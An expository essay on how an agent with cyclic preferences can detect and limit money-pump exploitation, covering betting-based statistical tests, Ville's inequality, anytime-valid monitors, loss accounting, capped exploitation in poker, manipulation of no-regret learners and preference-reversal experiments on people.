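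The multipliers come from comparing two hypotheses: that Mr. S. loses 55% of the time, as he suspects, and that the game is fair. If his suspicion is right, a loss is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 times as likely as in a fair game, and a win is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 times as likely. His imaginary wealth is the product of these ratios. Statisticians call this product a likelihood ratio, and it is how many times more probable his whole record is under his suspicion than under fair play. Shafer shows that every bet against a probability amounts to a likelihood ratio in favour of some alternative, and vice versa.

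If the suspicion is correct, the logarithm of Mr. S.'s imaginary wealth grows on average by

0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) ≈ 0.0524 − 0.0474 = 0.0050

per bet. To reach 20, the logarithm has to reach ln(20) ≈ 3.00, which takes about 3.00/0.0050 ≈ 600 bets. At the expected rate he will have lost 330 of them and won 270, and 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰ is indeed about 20. He will also have lost $60 of real money. If he had won and lost 300 bets each, his imaginary wealth would have dwindled to about 0.05.

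If Mr. S. wins only 40% of the time, the best multipliers are 1.2 after a loss and 0.8 after a win. The logarithm then grows on average by 0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020 per bet, so he needs about 150 bets, over which he loses about $30.

Smaller disadvantages therefore cost him more before he detects them. If he loses an average of e dollars per bet, he needs about 6/e² bets to reach 20 and loses about 6/e dollars in the process. At a win rate of 49%, he would need about 15,000 bets and lose $300. Individual runs vary widely around these averages. At a win rate of 45%, roughly one run in eight would reach 20 within 200 bets, and roughly one in seven would need more than 1,000.

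Choosing multipliers by their average logarithm, rather than by average winnings, avoids bets that could wipe out Mr. S.'s imaginary wealth. Suppose he doubled that wealth after every loss and gave it all up after a win. At a 45% win rate he would multiply it by 1.1 on average, a far better return than the cautious bet gives. But his first win would reduce it to zero, and he could never recover. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it. The use of logarithms goes back to John L. Kelly Jr., who pointed out in 1956 that they add up over repeated bets, so their long-run average determines how wealth grows.

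Even a moderate overbet can ruin the test. If Mr. S. uses the multipliers 1.2 and 0.8 when his true win rate is 45%, the logarithm of his imaginary wealth shrinks slightly on average, and he may never detect the exploitation. He usually won't know how large a disadvantage to look for. Ramdas and colleagues describe a remedy, the method of mixtures, in which the bettor divides the money among several strategies. If Mr. S. puts half his imaginary dollar into each pair of multipliers, his total reaches 20 once the better half has grown 40-fold. That takes about 740 bets at a win rate of 45% and at most about 185 at 40%, so not knowing the size of his disadvantage delays detection only a little.

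Mr. S. can also change the test partway through, which is useful when he doesn't know what the dean will offer next. Shafer imagines a weather forecaster who decides on a whim each day whether to forecast the rain or the temperature. A sceptic can still bet against him every day, and turning $1 into $1,000 over a year or two would be convincing evidence against the forecaster. Likewise, if the dean switches to bets on the weather, Mr. S. can stake the imaginary wealth he has built up so far on those.

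### What a score of 20 means

Imaginary wealth of 20 means that the record is 20 times as probable if Mr. S. wins 45% of his bets as it is if the bets are fair. It does not mean that the odds are 20 to 1 that the dean has an advantage, because those odds also depend on how plausible this was to begin with. According to Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

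If Mr. S. started with odds of 1 to 99 that he was at this disadvantage, the odds are now 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. To reach even odds he needs a likelihood ratio of 99, which takes about 920 bets and costs him $92. To reach odds of 20 to 1 he needs a ratio of 1,980, which takes about 1,500 bets and costs about $150.

An agent has some reason to start with low odds that it is being money-pumped. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* reports that a few months of on-and-off thought turned up no case in which someone makes money by trading a victim round a loop of preferences. That is one person's search, and a pump that works well may go unnoticed, but the result suggests that pumps are rarer than, say, overpriced insurance or rigged bets.

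Shafer sets no fixed threshold. In his view, multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention, and multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. In a shorter article, *On Testing by Imaginary Betting*, he adds that the degree of discredit depends partly on the players' reputation, and that cautious betting over many rounds is more persuasive than careless betting.

### Ville's inequality and the trouble with checking often

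Mr. S. will look at his record repeatedly, perhaps after every bet, so he needs to know how often a fair game would set off a false alarm at any time. The French mathematician Jean Ville answered this in 1939. If someone starts with wealth of 1 and makes only fair or unfavourable bets, without ever going into debt, the probability that his wealth ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c:

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

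For c = 20, the probability is at most 1/20. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) points out that this bound covers every round, however long the game runs.

If Mr. S. starts his imaginary betting with 1 and every bet is fair, the probability p that his wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. To see why, suppose he stops if it reaches 20. Because the bets are fair, his average final wealth cannot exceed 1. With probability p he finishes with at least 20, and otherwise he finishes with at least zero, so the average is at least 20p. Therefore 20p ≤ 1.

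This also explains the 17%. Suppose Mr. S. bets with 100 deans, of whom 99 are fair and one has an advantage. Each fair dean has at most a 5% chance of ever setting off the alarm, so up to about five of them will. The dean with the advantage will set it off too, so about one alarm in six is caused by the dean with the advantage.

An ordinary significance test does not give this protection. At the 5% level, such a test raises an alarm when results differ from expectation by about two standard errors, which happens 5% of the time in a fair game if one looks once, at a time fixed in advance. Each further look gives chance another opportunity. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, an article from 1978, lists how often a trial of two equally good treatments will produce at least one "significant" difference if the researchers test repeatedly as the results come in:

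| Number of 5% tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

*Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* gives the same figures for 1, 5 and 100 tests. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated surveys that ask people to choose between two descriptions. The simulated respondents chose at random, so any effect a test found was false. Ordinary tests after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, found an effect in about 35% of runs. Tests designed for continuous checking found one in fewer than 5%.

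The law of the iterated logarithm, which *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) discusses, implies that a false alarm is eventually certain. After n fair $1 bets, two standard errors equal 2√n dollars. But if the betting goes on forever, the running total will repeatedly get nearly √(2n × ln(ln n)) dollars away from zero. Since ln(ln n) has no upper limit, these swings eventually exceed any fixed number of standard errors.

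The statistician I. J. Good noted that a researcher could cheat by stopping at a suitable moment, but he thought the danger more theoretical than practical because the iterated logarithm grows with "fabulous slowness". His point is reasonable for strict thresholds, since the swings outgrow three standard errors only after about 10³⁹ bets. But they outgrow two standard errors after about 1,600, and the table shows that luck alone produces many false alarms well before then. An agent that checked its trades every day with a 5% test would probably accuse an honest partner within a few years.

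Ramdas and colleagues trace awareness of the problem back to the 1940s and call it an important source of results that other researchers cannot reproduce. In an anonymous survey they cite of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

A test that can be checked at any time needs more data than a single test planned in advance. Mr. S.'s disadvantage would amount to two standard errors after about 400 bets in a single ordinary test, while the betting test would take about 600. In the weak pump with a $1 fee and a $100 standard deviation, an agent that bet against its raw results would need about 60,000 rounds to reach 20, compared with 40,000 for a single test. With either test, the agent still needs to know the baseline.

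### Betting monitors

Ramdas and Wang's *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) sets two conditions for turning a hypothesis into a betting game. If the hypothesis is true, no strategy should be able to make money systematically, and if it is false, some strategy should make money in the long run. A betting monitor runs this kind of test continuously. It places imaginary bets against a hypothesis and raises an alarm when the winnings grow large.

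*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, October 2026) presents two theorems about such monitors. The paper is about machines that rely on a model of their surroundings, such as a robot that assumes its wheels slip a certain fraction of the time. The monitor watches what happens and raises an alarm if the model seems wrong. The model may give a range of probabilities, such as 65% to 85%, instead of an exact figure. Each imaginary bet then has to be fair or unfavourable to the monitor for every probability in the range.

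The first theorem uses Ville's inequality to show that if a betting monitor raises its alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most α. The second theorem compares betting monitors with any other monitor that keeps its lifetime risk of a false alarm to α. If the model describes its ranges by a finite set of linear limits, such as upper and lower bounds, then some betting monitor raises its first alarm at least as early as the other monitor on every history the model allows. The theorem shows that such a betting monitor exists, but whoever builds one still has to find good bets.

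Mr. S. might also be unsure of his own probabilities and believe only that his chance of losing each bet lies between 48% and 52%. For his imaginary bets to be fair over that whole range, he has to compare a 55% chance of losing with 52% instead of 50%. He therefore multiplies his imaginary wealth by 0.55/0.52 ≈ 1.058 after a loss and by 0.45/0.48 ≈ 0.938 after a win. He then needs about 1,660 bets to reach 20 and loses about $166, nearly three times what he would lose without this modest allowance for error.

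How quickly a monitor detects a problem depends heavily on what it measures. Kurečka and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves left or right along a line of 13 cells. According to the agent's model, each move goes the intended way with a probability between 65% and 85%. But a wind blows to the right, so 95% of the agent's moves to the right succeed and only 55% of its moves to the left do. The agent tries to go left 90% of the time.

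A monitor that knew the true probabilities in advance would raise the alarm after about 130 steps on average. One that learns the probabilities separately for every cell takes about 2,100 steps, because it relearns the same wind in each cell. One that uses only how well each outcome matched the prediction takes about 1,200. The design that Kurečka and colleagues propose takes about 350. It spreads its imaginary money over many betting strategies and can take the agent's position into account.

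If the agent goes left and right equally often, the monitor that considers only agreement with the prediction cannot detect the wind. The model's central estimate is that 25% of moves go the wrong way. In fact, 5% of moves to the right and 45% of moves to the left do so, which averages 25%. The model's estimate is wrong for both directions, but the errors cancel out in the overall rate, which is the only figure this monitor uses.

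Kurečka and colleagues then compared the designs in 925 test cases, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps in each. In the 148 cases where the model was right, every monitor had a false alarm rate below 5%. They measured missed problems in the runs where a monitor that knew the true probabilities had raised an alarm. Their new design missed 5.0% of these, the monitor based on agreement with predictions missed 15.8%, and the one that learns each state separately missed 21.5%. Most of the models came from artificially altering a correct one, so these rates may not carry over to mistakes that arise naturally, let alone to ones that an opponent exploits on purpose.

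An agent that monitors only its overall results can miss losses to one partner when gains from another offset them, much as an investor can miss a fund manager's fee when the market is rising. Suppose Mr. S. wins 40% of his bets with the dean and 60% of an equal number with the dean's secretary. He breaks even overall, just as he would with fair bets, so a monitor that checks only his total will find nothing wrong, even though he would do better to stop betting with the dean. Checking the total does, however, help to catch exploiters who take turns.

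Exploitation takes longer to detect when a partner plays fair at first. While the bets are fair, Mr. S.'s imaginary wealth tends to shrink, and after 1,000 of them it will typically be below 0.01. If the dean gets hold of the diary only then, Mr. S. needs about 1,600 more bets, instead of 600, to reach 20. Kurečka and colleagues note that a betting monitor can easily be turned into an "e-detector", a related test for detecting when a process stops fitting the model.

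### What an alarm leaves open

This kind of betting monitor tests an agent's probabilities, so it will miss a money pump if those probabilities are accurate. The woman with the lottery ticket expects it to win two times in three, and such tickets do win that often. Imaginary bets against that figure will not build up a large profit, however many tickets she holds, but the exploiter still collects a dollar or two on each one. To detect that loss, she has to compare her results with the no-trade baseline.

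When the alarm goes off, Mr. S. has evidence that his bets with the dean are not fair, but he does not know why. The dean may have read the diary. He may have noticed, as anyone could have, that students visit more often than staff, or he may like betting on students without knowing that this gives him an advantage. Mr. S. would lose the same amount in each of these cases, and his imaginary wealth would grow at the same rate. Mr. S. may also just have been unlucky.

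To find the cause of its losses, an agent has to change something about the situation and see what happens. Armstrong suggested this when another commenter described a client whose manager talks him through a series of trades that leave him where he would have been anyway, minus the fee. The client might be deciding inconsistently because of how the manager presents the choices, the manager might be lying about the value of the trades, or the client's preferences might violate independence.

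Mr. S. could ask to bet on students himself from now on. If students really are the more frequent visitors and the dean knows nothing more, Mr. S. will start to win 55% of the time. If the dean has been using the diary, he will want to keep choosing his side for each bet. But he might also refuse out of superstition about changing a winning arrangement, so a refusal would not prove that he meant to exploit Mr. S.

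## What should a loss monitor record, and what should it do?

Suppose Mr. S. drops any dean who takes him round the ring of contracts twice. At $60 a round, he loses $120 to a single dean, but he loses $6,000 if fifty deans take turns. This is the problem of several exploiters that the commenter on *Money pumping* raised. A single exploiter could take the same amount by using fifty different names.

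If Mr. S. keeps one account for everybody, as the reply to that comment suggested, he stops after losing $120, no matter how many deans there are.

### One account or many

Deans can defeat separate accounts for each dean more thoroughly by splitting each round between them. The dean of arts trades Mr. S. contract C for A, the dean of law trades him B for C, and the dean of medicine trades him A for B, each charging $20. He then holds A again and is $60 poorer, but each dean's account shows only a swap that he wanted.

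| Who trades with Mr. S. | Loss if he drops each dean after two full rounds | Loss if he stops when his overall loss reaches $120 |
|---|---|---|
| One dean, repeatedly | $120 | $120 |
| Fifty deans, two rounds each | $6,000 | $120 |
| Fifty deans, one round each | $3,000, and he drops nobody | $120 |
| Three deans, one exchange each per round | No limit | $120 |

The three deans need not be working together or even know about one another. Each may be selling a contract to someone who wants it. The overall account then correctly shows that Mr. S. is losing money, but nobody is to blame.

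A single account can also make him give up good trades. Suppose he gains $30 a month by swapping textbooks with a colleague. If he responds to the alarm by refusing all trades, he gets rid of the deans but also gives up $360 a year from the textbook swaps. Until the alarm goes off, those gains will partly hide his losses to the deans.

Mr. S. can avoid most of this by recording every trade separately, with the date, the partner, the goods and the price, and adding up the record in several ways. The overall total shows whether he is losing, the totals by partner show whether one dean is responsible, and the totals by type of goods show that the money is going on contracts, whoever sells them. Against the three deans, sorting by goods is the most useful, because he can stop trading contracts and keep trading textbooks. An exploiter could get round this too, with a ring of trades that runs through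 a job, a house and a car, so Mr. S. still needs the overall total.

Giving each partner a smaller loss allowance is not a good substitute. To keep his total loss to $120 with fifty possible deans, Mr. S. would have to stop trading with each one after losing $2.40, which is less than the price of one exchange.

### Money or utility

Mr. S. can record his losses in money, even though he cares about utility. One commenter on *Money pumping* warned against confusing the two, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. Mr. S. can allow for this by setting his trigger as a share of his wealth.

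But he cannot keep a running total of utility, because no utility function fits cyclic preferences. He could instead record how much each exchange is worth to him at the time, minus what he pays for it. If each is worth $25 and costs $20, he records a gain of $5. Every time the dean takes him through a full round of three exchanges, his recorded gain grows by $15, although he ends up with the same contract and $60 less.

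A monitor that records only money has the opposite fault, since it treats every purchase as a loss. It also misses losses other than money. If the dean asked for two hours of committee work per exchange instead of $20, the exchanges would not change Mr. S.'s bank balance.

Mr. S. should therefore record what he holds and what he has given up, and compare his whole position with the one he would have if he had never traded. After one round, he holds contract A, as he would have without trading, but he has $60 less. To see that he has lost, he only has to prefer more money to less.

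### When to act

A low trigger limits what an exploiter can take, but it also makes the agent leave more honest partners by mistake. How low to set it depends on the size of the two mistakes. Let G be what Mr. S. would gain by continuing to trade with an honest partner, and H what he would lose by continuing with an exploiter. On average, he does better to stop once

odds that the partner is exploiting him > G/H.

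No single threshold suits every partner. Suppose an honest partner would bring him $300 and an exploiter would take $6,000. He should then stop when the odds that his partner is an exploiter reach 1 to 20. If the odds started at 1 to 99, the evidence only has to multiply them by 99/20, or about 5. If the sums were reversed, he should wait for odds of 20 to 1, which takes evidence 400 times as strong.

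Mr. S. does best to finish a round he has started, so his rule should let him get back to A before he stops. A dean who knows this can charge more for the last exchange, up to the most Mr. S. would pay for it.

### Leaving, charging and revising

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop dealing with the exploiter. Mr. S. loses little by doing this if the exploiter has nothing else to offer, but he remains just as vulnerable to the next dean.

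He could instead keep trading but mentally add a charge to the asking price of every swap among the three contracts. Suppose that without this charge he would pay up to $20 to move from A to C, $30 from C to B, and $40 from B to A. A dean could then take up to $90 from him each round.

With an implicit charge of $21, Mr. S. will no longer pay anything for C, which seems to break the ring. But the dean can pay him $1 to take C, then sell him B for $9 and A for $19, and still make $27 a round. If the implicit charge is m dollars, the most a dean can make per round is

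(20 − m) + (30 − m) + (40 − m) = 90 − 3m,

so Mr. S. is only safe if m is at least $30, the average of the three prices.

That charge also makes him refuse deals that involve no trick. He originally preferred contract A to B by $40, so he would have traded A for B and any payment above $40. With the charge he wants $70, so he refuses an offer of B and $50 for A, although he prefers B and $50 to A.

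A commenter on *Money pumping* used a margin of this kind when he wanted a 10% improvement before he would exchange anything. He assumed his preferences were transitive but violated the other axioms. Another commenter thought the first would be safe from pumps, but pointed out that he would pass up certain gains, which is much the same as accepting certain losses.

Armstrong found a way to exploit the margin itself. The commenter feared that a failed exchange would leave him with neither item, but he would welcome that outcome if he held something he didn't want, such as a debt. Suppose he owes $100 and Armstrong offers to swap this for a debt of $105. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that the exchange will fail and leave him with no debt, he expects to owe 0.9 × $105 = $94.50, so he accepts. If exchanges never fail, ten swaps that each add 5% bring his debt to $163.

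A 10% margin may also be too small for someone whose preferences are cyclic. A trader might accept 0.9 barrels of wine for a barrel of oil, 0.9 barrels of beer for a barrel of wine, and 0.9 barrels of oil for a barrel of beer. One round of these trades leaves him with 0.9³, or about 73%, of his oil. If he demands 10% more than these amounts in each exchange, he still accepts 0.99 barrels for a barrel and loses about 3% of his oil each round.

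A trader who knows about the ring can see before he starts that swapping oil for wine will eventually leave him with less oil, and refuse. But if he consistently refuses every set of rates that would lose him oil, the rates at which he actually trades no longer form a ring.

Mr. S. could go further and change his preferences, though some would say this concedes that they were at fault. He would have to prefer A to C by $70, the sum of his preferences for A over B and for B over C. If he were only indifferent between A and C, the dean could swap his A for C without charge, sell him B for $30 and then A for $40, and make $70 a round. With the $70 preference, no dean can profit from taking him round the cycle, so he needs no charge and no monitor for these contracts.

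Another commenter on *Money pumping* cited the decision theorist Peter Fishburn for a way to choose sensibly while keeping cyclic preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may still have a favourite lottery over the three. If Mr. S. likes an equal chance of each contract at least as much as any other option, he can choose that lottery and has no reason to trade it. Armstrong replied that this does not help if the only trader offers only single contracts. The lottery also stops helping after the draw, when Mr. S. holds a single contract again.

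### Exploiters who know the rule

A dean who knows that Mr. S. stops at $120 can take $119 and leave. That may be tolerable once, but if Mr. S. starts a new account every January, the dean can take $119 a year, or $4,760 over forty years. If Mr. S. never starts a new account, the small costs of honest trading will eventually add up to $120, and he will stop trading with everyone. He could set aside $10 a month for those costs, but then an exploiter could take the $10.

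A patient exploiter can also wait until Mr. S. stops checking, or delay a betting monitor's alarm by playing fair for a long time first.

The dean could also start by giving Mr. S. money, say $600 over the first few months, and then begin to charge him. If Mr. S. acts only when he is $120 below the baseline, the dean can then take $720, but his net gain is still only $120. An exploiter gains nothing by giving gifts that cost him as much as they are worth to the victim.

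The dean gains if what he gives Mr. S. costs him less than it is worth to Mr. S. For example, if he hands out parking permits that are worth $600 to Mr. S. and cost the university nothing, he can then take $720 and keep all of it. Mr. S. ends up only $120 below his baseline, but he has lost everything the permits were worth to him.

He can prevent this by measuring from the highest point his account has reached. If he stops when he has fallen $120 below that peak, he keeps at least $480 of the permits' value. But he will also react to ordinary bad luck after a good run, even when he is well ahead overall.

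### Capping the loss in advance

An agent can also limit its possible losses in advance, so that its safety does not depend on detecting the exploiter. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested this approach in card games. Their main game is Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker with six cards and two betting rounds. They measured results in chips per hand, and each player puts in one chip at the start of a hand.

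In a two-player game like this, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least a certain average result against any opponent. If the program always played it, it would miss chances to profit from a weak opponent's mistakes. To exploit those mistakes, it has to depart from the equilibrium, and a clever opponent can take advantage of that.

Li and Huang's program looks for actions that the opponent takes too often or too rarely, and designs a strategy to profit from them. Before playing a new strategy, it calculates how much more the best possible opponent could win against that strategy than against the equilibrium strategy. It plays the new strategy only if the difference is at most 0.15 chips per hand. The calculation doesn't use the program's estimates of how its actual opponent plays, so errors in those estimates can't make the limit wrong.

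They tried the program against three adaptive opponents, in matches of 800 hands:

- The first worked out the best reply to the program's strategy every time that strategy changed. In the worst hand, the program's expected loss was 0.063 chips. Without the cap, it lost an average of 1.79 chips per hand.
- The second was a decoy. It showed a clear weakness until the program tried to exploit it, then switched to the best reply. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand, or about 7 chips over the match. Without the cap it lost 1.25 per hand, or about 1,000 chips.
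- The third played the equilibrium for 400 hands before making large mistakes. The program was slow to notice and kept to the equilibrium, so it missed some profit but stayed within its limit.

The expected losses, which leave out the luck of the cards, stayed within the calculated limits in all 12,000 hands, with a small allowance for rounding.

This safety reduces the program's winnings. Against 24 opponents with fixed flaws, it eventually won 0.209 chips per hand on average, while a player who knew each opponent's strategy would have won 1.169. Part of the gap comes from slow detection. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the program needs about 1,000 observations to confirm the difference, but 800 hands supply at most 155 observations of each type of situation. Among the 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread out, the program found enough evidence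 to act against one opponent within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

Mr. S. could cap his total spending on exchanging contracts at $120. He wouldn't need to judge the deans' motives, and the cap would hold whether they took turns, waited or let him win first. A cap also limits losses from the Upfront Money Pump, in which the agent pays the whole amount before a monitor has any loss to detect. But exchanges with honest deans would also count toward the $120, and once he had spent it, he would have to refuse even exchanges that were good for him.

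A total cap also differs from the cap in the card games, which applies to each hand. With a cap of 0.15 chips per hand, an opponent could in principle win 120 chips over 800 hands, and more if the program kept playing. Li and Huang can calculate the worst case only because their games are small and have known rules. A trader who doesn't know the next offer can limit what he pays, but may not be able to work out the worst that could happen to the goods he accepts.

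### Learners that minimise regret

Computer scientists have studied a more systematic way of learning from one's results. A learner chooses among the same actions many times, and its regret is the gap between what it earned and what it would have earned by always taking the best single action:

average regret = (total from the best single action − total earned) / number of rounds.

A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret shrinks towards zero, whatever the other players do. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) bounds the expected regret of a standard one. With two actions and payoffs that vary by at most $1, the algorithm's expected regret after 1,200 rounds is at most about 5 cents a round.

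If one of the actions is to refuse every trade, such a learner cannot fall far below the no-trade baseline on average. In the standard model, though, an action affects only the current round, while each of Mr. S.'s exchanges changes which contract he holds next. The guarantee applies to him only if we treat a whole trip round the ring as one action and refusing the trip as another, in which case he would soon learn to refuse.

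But a strategic partner can still take advantage of such a learner without pushing it below the baseline. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows this for a seller who offers one item every day. Each day, the item has a 50% chance of being worth 25 cents to the buyer, a 25% chance of being worth 50 cents, and a 25% chance of being worth $1. The buyer keeps a separate record for each value and almost always does what has paid best so far on days when the item had that value.

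Suppose this goes on for 1,200 days. The seller could expect to earn $300 in total by charging the best fixed price. Instead, he gives the item away for the first 600 days and charges $1 from then on.

- On days when the item is worth $1, the buyer always takes it.
- On days when it is worth 50 cents, the buyer gained 50 cents each time while it was free and now loses 50 cents each time. The earlier gains last until the final day, so it keeps buying.
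- On days when it is worth 25 cents, the buyer gained 25 cents each time and now loses 75 cents. Its gains run out after 200 more days, and it stops.

The seller collects about $400. The buyer is never below the no-trade baseline in any of its three records, so a monitor that compared the buyer's results with never buying would raise no alarm. Yet on about 150 days the buyer pays $1 for something it values at 50 cents. It gains $150 overall, but would have gained $300 if the seller had charged 25 cents every day. Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller who offers more choices of bid can take almost everything the item is worth to the buyer, which is $600 here.

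Braverman and colleagues argue that only someone who knows the seller's plan would find it obvious that the buyer should stop when the price goes up. The buyer can't tell whether the high prices are "the new norm and not an anomaly". They offer a better algorithm, in which the buyer also compares its results with how it would have done by acting as if the item were worth less. Its record for 50-cent days would then show that it would have done better to stop on day 800, as it did on 25-cent days. Against a buyer like this, the seller can do no better in the long run than charge the best fixed price.

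*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extended the result from auctions to games in general. In its example, the partner chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. Each cell gives the partner's payoff and then the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

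If the partner committed to a fixed strategy, even a random mixture, and the learner made its best reply, the partner could get at most 0 per round. Economists call this maximum the Stackelberg value.

The partner does better by playing Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. During the first half, the learner settles on Left. By halfway, its record shows a small total gain for Left, about −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Once the partner switches to Bottom, Left's total soon falls below zero and the learner moves to Right. Middle now pays 1 every round, but its total is so low that it doesn't get back to 0 until the end. So the learner stays with Right, and the partner earns 2 a round, or nearly 1,000 in total.

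The learner finishes with about 0, so it has lost nothing, but it could have earned almost 500 by playing Middle in the second half. It missed those earnings because its record, though accurate, was out of date.

Deng and colleagues show that the partner cannot do this if the learner has only two actions, or if one player's gain is always the other's loss. He also fails if the learner has no swap regret, meaning that the learner does as well as it would have done by replacing any one of its actions with another every time it used that action. Hartline explains that such a learner keeps a separate record for each action it takes. When it moves to Right, it starts a new record of how well Left, Middle and Right do in the rounds when it plays Right. Middle is soon ahead, and the learner switches to it.

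A loss monitor could copy this by sorting its record by the agent's own choices as well as by trading partner and goods. For example, someone who has just switched banks would compare the new bank's charges with what its rivals have charged since the switch, and ignore what they charged five years ago.

According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents (2024)*, a partner facing a learner with no swap regret does best in the long run by playing his Stackelberg strategy in every round, so he gains nothing from decoys or changes of strategy. But this protection can take a long time to work. Hartline gives a game in which a wrong choice costs the learner very little and earns the partner a lot. If it costs the learner 1 cent and earns the partner $1, an average regret of half a cent per round is enough to give the partner 50 cents per round. Hartline adds that games with private information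 or several moves per round require stronger conditions than no swap regret.

Ordinary regret compares the learner's results with what another action would have earned if everyone else had behaved the same, but a partner who reacts to the past would have behaved differently. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games (2026)* proposes a measure that accounts for these reactions, and algorithms that reduce it under certain conditions. The no-trade baseline also avoids the problem when the goods do not depend on the partner, because an agent that refuses every offer ends up with the same holdings whatever it is offered.

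Later work also studies groups of learners. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, designed an auction that takes the full expected value from several buyers who choose bids based on what has earned them the most so far. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider a marketplace whose owner wants to profit from sellers who each use a learning algorithm. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may gain by manipulating the sellers as a group.

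Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the sellers jointly if they all take part. The sellers must know one another's payoffs and, in every round, compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no seller would gain by deviating alone. They don't need a shared secret source of random numbers. Collina and colleagues also prove that no fast algorithms can give both this joint protection and no regret in every game unless there is a fast way to compute such equilibria, which most computer scientists doubt.

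## Do people who are money-pumped notice and change?

Experimenters have run money pumps on real people, using an inconsistency that psychologists call preference reversal: someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they turned down. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, first reported it. Several experiments used this pair of bets:

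- The safe bet has a 35-in-36 chance of winning $4 and a 1-in-36 chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has an 11-in-36 chance of winning $16 and a 25-in-36 chance of losing $1.50.

The safe bet and the long shot are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safe bet but ask a higher price to sell the long shot. Braga's (2003) review of this research, *Preference Reversal*, reports that 32% of the choices in Lichtenstein and Slovic's real-money experiment fitted this pattern and 5% fitted the opposite one. The economists Grether and Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979 but reproduced it.

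The experimenters gave people a reason to state honest prices. Each person named the lowest price they would accept for a bet, and the experimenter then drew an offer at random. If the offer was at least that price, the person sold the bet at the offer, and otherwise played it. Someone who asked too much risked missing an offer they would have liked, and someone who asked too little risked selling too cheaply. (Braga points out that this reasoning assumes independence, so a person who violates that axiom might seem to reverse without having cyclic preferences.)

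Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. An exploiter sells her the long shot for $5, trades her the safe bet for it, and then buys the safe bet back for $3. She again has no bet but is $2 poorer, so this is a strong pump.

### One student's reaction

In an interview transcript by Lichtenstein and Slovic, Lichtenstein talks a student through an imaginary round. The long shot offered an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. The safe bet offered a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. The student had chosen the safe bet all three times, but priced the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400.

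Lichtenstein sold him the long shot for 550 points and offered to swap it for the safe bet. Before the round was over, he said, "I'm losing money." She then offered him 401 points for the safe bet, and he accepted, which left him 149 points down. Like Mr. S., he was right to finish the round, because by then he held a bet he valued at 400 points.

The student noticed the loss at once but did not know what to do about it. He was sure he would be happier playing the safe bet. He thought he might reconsider his price of 550 for the long shot, but lowering it below 400 felt wrong to him, something he would do "just to make myself look rational". He had apparently reached 550 by taking about a third of 1,600 and ignoring the likely loss of 150. Counting that loss, the long shot was worth about 385 points on average, so a price just below 400 would have been closer to its average value than 550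 was.

### The experiments with real losses

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien published an experiment in 1985 in which people lost real money this way. According to Braga, each person made six choices between pairs of bets and priced all twelve bets, then repeated both tasks in a second run. After each run, the experimenter took each person in one group through one round of the pump for every pair on which that person had reversed. Nobody had told these people about the pump, but they knew the experimenter could make any trades that fitted their answers. Another group did the same tasks without the pump.

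| Group | Reversals per person, first run | Second run | Average price gap in a reversal, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent after someone pumps them. Reversals fell by 34% in the pumped group and by 11% in the group that wasn't pumped. But the pumped group started with more reversals, before anyone had lost money, and finished with nearly the same number as the other group, so some of its improvement may have been a return to normal after an unusual first run. The price gap shrank by a similar amount in both groups, $1.50 and $1.38. A rough estimate of how much each person could lose to a pump, the number of reversals multiplied by their average size, fell by 64% in the pumped group and 37% in the other. The pump probably had some effect,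 but practice alone seems to account for a good part of the change.

Chu and Chu (1990) found a clearer effect with a simpler procedure. As Braga describes it, 83 people each considered three pairs of bets, one pair at a time. For each pair, they stated which bet they preferred and a "fair" price for each bet, knowing they might have to make any trade that fitted their answers. If a person's answers were inconsistent, the experimenter took that person through one round of the pump for real money and asked about the same pair again, repeating this until the answers were consistent.

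On the first pair, 29 of the 83 people (35%) reversed, and they took 1.7 rounds on average to stop. The number who reversed fell to 16 (19%) on the second pair and 7 (8%) on the third.

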